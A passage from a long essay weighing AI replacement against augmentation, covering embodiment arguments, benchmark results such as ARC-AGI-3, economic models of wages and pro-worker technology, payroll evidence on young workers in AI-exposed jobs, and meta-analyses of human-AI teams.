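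Much office work consists of exchanging text, such as letters to claimants, and there the body may matter little. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) argues that many bodily features make no difference in digital conversation with chatbots, but start to matter when the conversation leads to activities more closely tied to bodily movement. For example, a nurse who tells a patient "lean on me" must be able to support the patient's weight.

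Robots have bodies but still lack much of what the social premise describes. In *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025) complain that today's robots learn nearly everything before installation, from data that ignores the particular home or workplace. They cite a study in which the handwriting and wear on hospital record cards contributed to physicians' decisions. A robot trained elsewhere would not know how to use such marks. If it can't adapt, the staff will adapt to it, and wards will grow more alike, an effect that Kuehn and colleagues call "steamrolling". Their evidence for the effect comes from writing, where one estimate is that 35 per cent of computer-science abstracts are in the style of a language model, so its extension to robots is a guess. They conclude from the same premises that agents should be made more socially embedded,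 not abandoned, and they want robots that learn from the people around them and change with them.

### *How AI Fails Us*

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) uses the social premise to argue against the leading AI companies. Its seven writers include economists, a political theorist and Michael Jordan, whose three categories appeared earlier. They criticize a vision they call "actually existing AI", which they found in the stated missions of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. In this vision, developers measure progress by competition with people, prize machines that work without human input, and concentrate money and decisions in a few hands. Siddarth and colleagues think the first two lead to the third. If developers get credit for what a machine does alone, the result looks more impressive when they spend more money on it and involve fewer people.

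They consider competition with people a poor guide to what is useful. Video conferencing, for example, helps people communicate without copying any human ability. A machine far below human level at a task replaces nobody, and one far above it can do things that people never could. A machine near human level mostly takes over work that people already do, with little gain. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it works on a problem where computers already did better than people and gives medical scientists something to build on. They object only to making automation the goal.

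They argue against autonomy on the grounds that intelligence is "not an autonomous but a social and relational quality". They cite research on cultural evolution suggesting that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they knew. They also argue that computation has limits, since describing one student's preferences over every possible timetable for one term can take more storage than all the world's computers have. No system can optimise something as complicated as a good society by itself, so a system should gain more from consulting others than from working alone.

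Siddarth and colleagues add that autonomous systems are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. Social media companies, for example, pursued clicks and time spent because these were easy to count, although they were poor guides even to customer satisfaction. The researchers would build systems with narrower purposes and embed them in institutions where people can notice when a measure has gone wrong.

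As an alternative, they propose "digital plurality", a range of projects that complement existing human abilities, let people take part in setting goals, and build on one another. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with online democracy. They support efforts to make autonomous systems safer and fairer, but doubt that these efforts go far enough, and compare them to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France.

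The argument's weak point is the word "autonomous", which can mean either cut off from others or free of human direction. The agent in the benefits office works without human direction, but it still uses regulations that a legislature wrote, letters from claimants and records from employers. The history of stone tools shows that isolated minds achieve little, but this is not evidence against a machine that learns from the written record of a whole society. If anything, it helps to explain why language models became so capable. The argument from Goodhart's law is stronger, because a more competent agent does more damage when it pursues the wrong measure.

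A year before ChatGPT's release, Siddarth and colleagues counted GitHub Copilot, then a new aid for programmers, as a step away from autonomous AI. Developers have since used similar models to build agents that write software with little supervision. A product that complements people may therefore be an early version of one that replaces them.

### Sediment in language

Ken Archer, who leads work on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University in Sweden, offer a newer version of the argument in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*. They grant that language models are intelligent in some sense and try to explain both their abilities and their failures. Drawing on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, they ask readers to imagine someone walking round a car. Its colours and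 outlines keep changing, but she sees the same car throughout. Then she notices a scrape, stops, and sees the car as a thing that has the properties of being red, smooth and damaged. A sentence can now express this structure, which perception has already supplied.

According to Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, which summarises the two men's research paper, human language preserves traces of such structures, and a language model learns how they relate. This lets the model write sensibly about cars without having walked round one. The same account says that models make things up because they extend patterns in text with no experience to correct them, whereas a person who suspects that the scrape is only dirt can rub it and find out. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) gives a similar picture from the history of writing. It calls the language model the opposite of an avant-garde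 experiment, since the model recombines the inherited genres and associations that the avant-garde tried to break.

Archer and Wiltsche go further than most critics by inferring that models can't generate truly new relations between concepts. They call this a "structural boundary" and deny that it is simply an engineering limitation. If they are right, larger models of the same kind will still be unable to generate such relations.

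The claim about correction applies to a model that has only learned to continue text. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to pass a test. An agent that runs its own program gets any error message back. In the benefits office, a payslip can show that the agent's estimate of someone's wages was wrong. These corrections come from outside the model's training text, though they are much less than what a person gets from living among people and things.

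Archer also concludes, in *AI is Not Artificial*, that because AI presupposes human intelligence, it is not beyond human understanding or control. That doesn't follow, since people also made financial markets and can't always understand or control them.

### Results on unfamiliar problems

The main evidence for a structural boundary is the "compositionality gap". Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for cases where a model answers two simple questions correctly but fails on a question that combines them. A model might correctly give the year Justin Bieber was born and the winner of that year's Masters golf tournament, but not who won the Masters in the year Bieber was born. In the GPT-3 models they tested, the gap stayed at about 40 per cent as the models got bigger, which is what Archer and Wiltsche's theory would predict. But Press and colleagues also narrowed the gap without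 giving the model a body, by having the model write out and answer the simpler questions first.

ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly, using small puzzle games that an AI agent has not met before and whose rules it has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the non-profit that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, at a cost of about $26,000. With different software connecting the model to the games, it scored 99.9 per cent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels and took an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human players.

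The lower score is better for comparing models, because the standard software favours no developer. The higher one shows what Astra can do when the software suits it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew long. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official software, so part of the apparent inability to learn came from having no record of earlier reasoning.

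Astra has also done very well in mathematics. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur by an AI engineer, reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

These results are hard to reconcile with a structural boundary on new combinations. Archer and Wiltsche could reply that the games and problems use familiar ideas, such as walls, colours and numbers, and so require no truly new concept. But people also make new ideas out of old ones. To keep the boundary testable, its defenders would have to name in advance a combination that people can make and models can't.

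A better reply is that these tests pose a different kind of problem from those people face in the real world. ARC Prize cautions that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and don't capture the real world's complexity. Most benchmark mathematics problems likewise have answers that someone can check. A housing appeal, by contrast, may depend on a missing document, a frightened witness or a rule whose writers didn't foresee the case, and months may pass before anyone learns that the decision was wrong. Results on realistic work would be more informative, but the news site EconoTimes noted in late October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of tasks from paid occupations.

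### The bitter lesson and the robot hand

The missing assumption, that there is no other way to get human results, has a poor record. Dreyfus scorned chess programs in 1965, and in 1967 one called Mac Hack beat him. He was right that strong human players recognise promising moves without searching through thousands of alternatives. But in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of them.

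Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built in what they knew about the subject or about how people think. This helped for a while, but then progress slowed, and simpler methods that could use ever more computing power overtook this approach. Sutton recommended two such methods, search and learning. He argued that researchers should stop trying to put the contents of human minds into machines and instead build machines that can make discoveries for themselves.

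Language models only partly fit the lesson, because they use vast amounts of computing power but learn from what people have already written. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticised them for imitating people and for lacking a goal against which events in the world could show them to be right or wrong. Archer and Wiltsche make a similar diagnosis, but they conclude that AI should extend human intelligence, while Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience. So the diagnosis alone doesn't favour augmentation.

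The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He returned to the dispute in September 2025 with *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which argues that the successes depended on human knowledge. In speech recognition, for instance, engineers usually divide the sound into short slices and frequency bands before the learning begins, using methods from telephone research on what listeners need to hear to understand speech.

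Brooks believes that nobody has done the equivalent for touch. Tesla and Figure train their human-shaped robots largely on videos of people doing manual tasks. Video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it presses or when something starts to slip. Training robots on repeated demonstrations has worked for folding towels, where errors of one to three centimetres do no harm. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

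Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect human-shaped robots to take over manual work within decades, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks considers the money going into them wasted. Brooks has a financial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investors. His argument also rests on missing data, which better sensors could supply. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but he expects them to look like neither people nor today's models. A body seems to matter for manual work, but a robot may not need a human-shaped one.

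Whether poor manual skill counts against a machine's general intelligence depends partly on the definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that one prominent framework for grading progress towards AGI leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters an ordinary American home and makes coffee. Leaving physical tasks out of a definition implies that mental work is the kind that matters, and would let a company claim it had built general intelligence even if its machine couldn't change a bed.

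### Presence, trust and accountability

The kind of evidence that people will still be needed differs for each of these. For presence, it comes mainly from robotics. Dressing a patient, repairing old pipes and clearing up after a toddler all require hands that can deal with things nobody arranged in advance. Brooks gives good reasons to think that robots trained on video alone will struggle with such work, but his examples date from 2025, and a new kind of sensor or training could make them outdated.

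Experiments suggest that people care about the source of a message as well as its content. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that recipients felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. Because the AI's wording was already good enough, a better model would not necessarily remove this effect. However, people who grow up with chatbots may react differently.

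Trust also matters among colleagues. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Schmutz and colleagues (2024) which found that adding an AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust. People tend to overestimate the AI at first and trust it less as they learn its limits. These problems may come from particular systems or from what people expect of them, and better design could correct either.

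Accountability depends more on law and custom than on anything a laboratory can measure. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people a right to human intervention in many decisions with legal effects that a machine makes alone. This rule reflects what legislators wanted and isn't evidence that the machine decides badly. A company can also pay for the harm its machines do. Enough money may satisfy a passenger injured by a robotaxi, but compensation does not explain or reopen a refused appeal.

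### If agents catch up

The claim that agents can't match people is empirical, so a new result can quickly weaken it. Even if that claim is false, the normative claim that people should remain the ones who act can still be true. If a machine could work out, more reliably than an election, which party each citizen would choose after careful thought, most people would still want to vote, because an election gives a government its authority as well as measuring opinion. The Vatican's defence of human dignity likewise contains no prediction about machines, and the worry of Siddarth and colleagues about concentrated power becomes more serious if agents succeed.

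People can also accept every premise about bodies and societies and still want artificial agents for places that have no doctor or interpreter.

But the normative claim has a drawback that grows as agents improve. Suppose that caseworkers in the benefits office wrongly refuse five appeals in every hundred and the agent only two. Keeping the caseworkers in charge would then deny three more claimants in every hundred the money they are due. Someone might accept this so that every claimant can put her case to a person, or might keep people only for writing the rules and hearing a second appeal. A defender of augmentation who argues only that agents are incompetent doesn't have to make that choice.

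## Who gains when AI replaces people, and who gains when it assists them?

If the benefits office puts the agent in charge, claimants may get quicker decisions and the city saves money, but the caseworkers lose their wages. Who gains is less clear if the office gives the caseworkers a drafting aid instead. They might earn more because each settles more appeals. But the office might need fewer of them, or find that less experienced people can now do the job for lower pay. Economists call a machine a complement if it makes human work more valuable, and a substitute if it replaces that work. The same aid can be a complement to one caseworker and a substitute for another.

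### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, businesses and governments put too much effort into machines that copy people. He thinks such machines weaken workers and create less value than machines that let people do new things.

A worker can ask for more pay when her employer can't easily do without her. A building firm will pay a bulldozer driver more than someone with a shovel, because the bulldozer makes an hour of work worth more and still needs a driver. But if a machine does the worker's job, the employer can compare its cost with her wage, and she has little to bargain with. Brynjolfsson traces this bargaining power to knowledge. A mechanic carries his knowledge in his head and takes it with him when he leaves. Once a company has that knowledge in digital form, it can own it, copy it and manage without him.

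A government could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. Brynjolfsson accepts that this could work in principle. But people living on such payments would no longer produce anything the owners needed, so they could do little if the owners decided to stop paying. The trap is that people who have lost their economic power, and with it much of their political power, have no means of regaining either.

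Brynjolfsson argues that copying people also limits the value created. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would have been far poorer and less healthy than people today, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time. Similarly, robot cashiers would have saved a bookshop a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

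The story of Daedalus depends on machines that can do only what the Greeks were already doing. A machine that could do everything a person can could also do research and invent new products, and the Greeks themselves would have had more time to invent. So the limit applies to automating a fixed list of tasks, and a sufficiently capable human-like agent might escape it. The argument about bargaining power would still hold, and would become more serious, because such an agent could also take over any new work its inventions created.

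### A simple model of the wage bill

A small model makes the argument about pay more exact. Imagine the economy as a long list of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Assume that buyers spend the same amount on every task, so that if people do 60 per cent of the tasks, they receive 60 per cent of the income. The wage bill, meaning the total pay of all workers, is then:

wage bill = labour's share of tasks × output

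Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 0.60, so workers receive 60 and the owners of the machines receive 40. Machines then take over a quarter of the human tasks, and labour's share falls to 0.45. If output stays at 100, the wage bill falls to 45. For the wage bill to return to 60, output would have to rise by a third, to about 133 (60 ÷ 0.45). The owners' income would then have grown by 83 per cent.

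| | Labour's share | Output | Wage bill | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Automation, output up 10 per cent | 0.45 | 110 | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Automation, output up a third | 0.45 | 133.3 | 60 | 73.3 |
| People do the same tasks faster | 0.60 | 110 | 66 | 44 |
| People get new tasks | 0.65 | 110 | 71.5 | 38.5 |

New tasks for people raise both output and labour's share of it, so the wage bill must go up. In this example the owners end up with slightly less than before, which suggests one reason companies might prefer to invest in automation.

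The model gives total pay but not how many people share it, or whether a clerk who loses a task gets a new one. It also leaves out changes in spending and ownership. If automated goods become very cheap, people may spend a smaller part of their income on them and more on things that people still make, and labour's share would then recover somewhat. Workers can also own shares in the machines, the remedy that Kausik (2022), in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, prefers to steering the technology.

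Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that workers' share of the value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. With that decline, manufacturing's value added had to rise by about 61 per cent to keep the sector's wage bill level. In the whole economy, labour's share fell from 58 to 52 per cent, so value added had to rise by about 12 per cent to keep the wage bill level. They associate both declines with automation, although foreign trade also changed a great deal in those years.

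Labour's share of national output in 2020 was about 60 per cent in North America and about 52 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. If automation were all that mattered, the share should be lowest in the richest countries, which have automated the most. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute North America's higher share mainly to the creation of new work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

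But new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. Until about 1980, much of it appeared in factories and offices, where machines were also taking over tasks. After 1980, automation kept removing factory and clerical jobs, but many of the new jobs were professional, technical or managerial and required more formal education. So a typist could lose her job even as total wages in the country grew.

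### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, and two colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. Mechanics need special training, and those without a federal certificate have to work under someone who has one.

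The Aviation Maintenance Automator consists of cameras and other sensors on a hard hat, with software that works out what to inspect and how to repair it. The wearer only has to follow instructions, so the tool keeps a person in the job but replaces that person's skill. In Licklider's words, the wearer is there "more to help than to be helped". Airlines could hire people without a certificate, and pay would fall even if they hired more mechanics, because they would no longer need the expertise.

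The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant is for people who already know the work. A mechanic sends it photographs and readings from the aircraft, and it suggests tests and repairs and completes the paperwork. With its help he can handle rarer faults than before. But a novice can also use it to do repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans. As more people become able to do the difficult work, a veteran's pay may fall, even though the tool has made him better at his job.

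AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them once they start. Demand for this work is growing, and by assumption, almost nobody does it yet. The mechanics gain a new skill without competing with anyone who already has it.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. Most real tools mix several of them, as the AMT Assistant does.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Good for workers? |
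|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | A cable-laying robot; the Automator | Falls | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A fingertip oxygen meter that replaces a blood test; part of the AMT Assistant | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
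| Creates new human tasks | Fibre-optic cabling; AMT Liftoff | Rises | Yes |

Making people faster can lower their pay because it can lower the price of what they sell. Suppose an electrician wires two offices a week at $1,000 each, and a better tool lets him wire three in the same hours. If every electrician buys the tool and competition brings the price down to $600, customers gain, but he earns $1,800 a week instead of $2,000. If cheaper wiring led people to order much more of it, the price might fall only to $800, and he would earn $2,400.

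Making expertise more widely available helps some workers and hurts others because scarce skills earn more. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in the United States controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of supervised practice. A tool that let crossing guards direct aircraft safely would greatly help them, but it would also sharply reduce controllers' pay.

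Who gains also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which might automate the storytelling that studios pay them for. Similarly, the drafting aid's effect on caseworkers depends partly on what the office pays them for. If it pays them mainly for their judgement, a machine that types letters leaves them the valuable part of the job.

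The conclusion that only new human tasks are unambiguously good for workers is partly true by definition, because Acemoglu and colleagues count a task as fully new only if it needs scarce expertise. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. They regard these jobs as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because the skills were common or easy to learn and so the pay was low. They also admit that a technology like AMT Liftoff may be rare, and that spacecraft mechanics would have reason to dislike a later version that trained their competitors faster.

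Their real examples are also less certain than the imaginary ones. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, gives its engineers an AI tool that reads data from factory machinery and drafts maintenance advice. The engineers can reportedly now write a report in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. The company could equally manage with fewer engineers, unless customers order more maintenance or the engineers use the saved time for harder problems.

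### When everyone can do it

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, found this definition of "pro-worker" paradoxical because it requires a technology both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise commands a high price largely because few people have it, so the more widely a tool spreads an ability, the less workers can charge for it.

Gans thinks most people would say that a tool that let less expert people do experts' work was good for workers. As a professor, he does much the same by teaching. The few people who could read and write once earned a good income from it, and universal schooling ended that advantage. He has never heard anyone call universal schooling bad for workers for this reason, and he doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues would.

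Both requirements can be met when demand grows faster than the supply of skilled people. Fibre-optic cabling, for example, gave electricians a new ability and builders a reason to pay for it. The definition is therefore consistent, but it covers fewer technologies than its wording suggests. The comparison with schooling is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues call such technologies mixed, not harmful, and acknowledge the gains to newcomers. But a definition based on the price of expertise gives a lot of weight to people who already have it. A patient who can't afford a specialist may be glad if a nurse can now do the same test.

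Gans also doubts that anyone can classify a tool before people use it. Acemoglu and colleagues present an AI teaching aid as good for teachers because they could concentrate on pupils who need help and schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans would like to believe this, but points out that the aid might instead let less qualified people teach. That would help places short of teachers but could lower teachers' pay. He would rather start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, than by promoting a favoured kind of machine.

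### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

Three years earlier, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had challenged the distinction between automation and augmentation more generally in *The Turing Transformation*. They were answering writers such as Brynjolfsson who want researchers to turn from copying people to assisting them. The three argue that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation," as they put it in an article for the Rotman School of Management, because a machine built to copy a human task can assist everyone who lacked the skill for it.

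Taxi driving is a good example. Drivers once had to know a city's streets, and in many places they also needed an expensive permit. Navigation software automated route-finding, and ride-hailing companies such as Uber found ways around the permits. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Established drivers' knowledge of the streets lost its value, but millions of people without that knowledge could now earn money by driving.

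Agrawal and colleagues use the name "Turing Transformation" for the possibility that automating some tasks raises the value of many workers' other skills, lets more people do the remaining work, increases total pay and perhaps reduces inequality. They also warn that an aid that makes a few highly paid specialists even more productive may widen the gap between them and everyone else, though it is clearly augmentation. They think the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks are automated than on whether any are.

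The Automator could make pay more equal while lowering total pay. Suppose it brings one newcomer into the trade for every existing mechanic. The mechanic earned $79,000, and the newcomer would have earned $40,000 elsewhere. If both now earn $55,000, the newcomer gains $15,000 and the mechanic loses $24,000, so together they earn $9,000 less. If both earn $60,000, together they earn $1,000 more, although the mechanic still loses $19,000. A supporter of the Turing Transformation would need the second outcome, or something close to it, and the tool itself doesn't guarantee that.

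The argument also holds only if the machine leaves something for newcomers to do. Navigation software left the driving to people, so more of them could work as drivers. A driverless taxi also does the driving, so passengers and fleet owners gain instead. The Turing Transformation therefore gives a good reason not to object to every tool that automates a task. It gives much weaker support to an agent that can do the entire job, unless displaced workers can move to other jobs where the agent's services make them more productive.

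### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data offer a partial test of these theories. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) reported a relative fall of 16 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The study used records from the payroll processor ADP and ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

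In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of the youngest group had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16 per cent, which was adjusted for events at particular firms. By the newer measure, the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

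There was no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 per cent overall. Firms hired fewer exposed young workers but did not dismiss them more often than others. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, so there is little sign yet of the relative fall in wages that one might expect from theory. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary, and the records omit bonuses and share awards.

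Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared uses of AI that automate tasks with uses that complement the worker. They used data from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude sorts conversations with users into these two kinds. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and below 1 point for people over 40. More recent usage data gave similar results.

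Complementary use of AI had no clear relation to employment among young workers. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use, and among those over 50 it was about 1.5 points higher. These results fit the view that AI that substitutes for workers affects them differently from AI that complements them, but the gains from complementary use went to people who were already established.

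This fits poorly with the idea that assistance mainly helps novices catch up. AI may let a novice do a veteran's work, as the AMT Assistant example suggests, but it may also let veterans do work they used to give to novices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models replace written knowledge, which recent graduates mostly rely on, better than knowledge gained through practice. In their data, occupations that depend heavily on practical experience had faster employment growth among older workers.

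A weakness of the comparison is that it relies on how people use one company's product. Someone who asks Claude to write a whole program counts as automating a task, even if she keeps her job and produces twice as much. The index doesn't record whether her employer decided to hire one fewer programmer.

There are also doubts about the 19 per cent. The gap for the youngest workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but it halved to 9 when the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree. That may mean something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI hurts graduates in particular. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been relative to other occupations before the boom, so the later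 fall went well beyond a return to normal.

The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagreed most about education, health and public administration. It seems reasonable to believe that young people in exposed office jobs have fallen behind, but risky to apply the payroll figure to the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three researchers' own summary, does not treat any single study as definitive.

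### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find a correlation of 0.77 between how much AI can help with an occupation and how easily it can be done from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler argue that studies of AI may be measuring the effects of remote work. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so a firm gets less out of hiring one.

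Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analyzed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyzed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

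The timing also supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the economist David Deming's newsletter, Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on the payroll data. When they accounted for remote work using the same measure, their 18-point gap fell only to 15 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The two teams use different records and define "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues go by the worker's age, while Lambert and Schindler go by the post and the worker's career history. Neither team has shown that these differences account for the disagreement. Brynjolfsson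 and colleagues also point out that remote work does not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025, before the latest widening of the gap.

Deming's title suggests that both explanations could be right. If remote work turned junior jobs into separate tasks done and handed over on a computer, it also made those tasks easier to give to an AI. There would then be no clean way to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI.

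Other evidence is inconclusive. In *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, Bertheau (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen since late 2022 by 28.3 per cent in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, without a wave of dismissals. This resembles the American pattern, but a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs isn't enough to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and some sign that it was higher where remote work was more available. Openings in exposed occupations could still have fallen, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job and not count as unemployed.

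Lambert and Schindler think their explanation is more hopeful because managers can learn to supervise and train beginners who work from home. If employers are giving beginners' tasks to AI, better management will not bring those jobs back. Some of the systems responsible may be aids rather than agents. For example, a benefits office could stop hiring trainees because experienced caseworkers with a good drafting aid no longer need their help.

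## Do people working with AI outperform people or AI alone?

A benefits office whose caseworkers use an AI drafting aid needs to compare their results with those of the AI alone, as well as those of caseworkers alone. Suppose that out of every hundred appeals, caseworkers alone decide 80 correctly, the AI alone 90, and caseworkers with the AI 86. The aid helps caseworkers decide 6 more appeals correctly, which is the assistance gain. Synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. There is no synergy here, because the office would make 4 fewer mistakes if it let the AI decide by itself.

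The relevant comparison depends on the office's options. If the law requires a person to decide, the office can't use the AI alone, so the assistance gain is the relevant figure. If the office is free to choose, it needs a reason other than performance to keep a team without synergy, such as giving claimants someone who can answer for the decision.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another marks essays out of ten, so researchers first convert every result into a common unit, the standardised effect size g:

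g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. Researchers also make a small correction for experiments with few participants. If caseworkers' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the gain of 6 in the example is a g of 0.6. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average caseworker with the aid scores higher than about 69 per cent of caseworkers without it.

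*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did much better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The paper reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

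In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor that updates itself. AI agents look for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The first analysis covered mostly older systems, such as programs that classify images, while *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. The two analyses share almost no studies, but their results are similar.

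| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Assistance gain | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The synergy figures don't show that teams have got worse, because their margins of error overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in the first analysis and −0.52 to −0.18 in the second) and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. Only 9 per cent of the newer effect sizes come with a result for the AI alone, so the rest don't show whether the person was needed.

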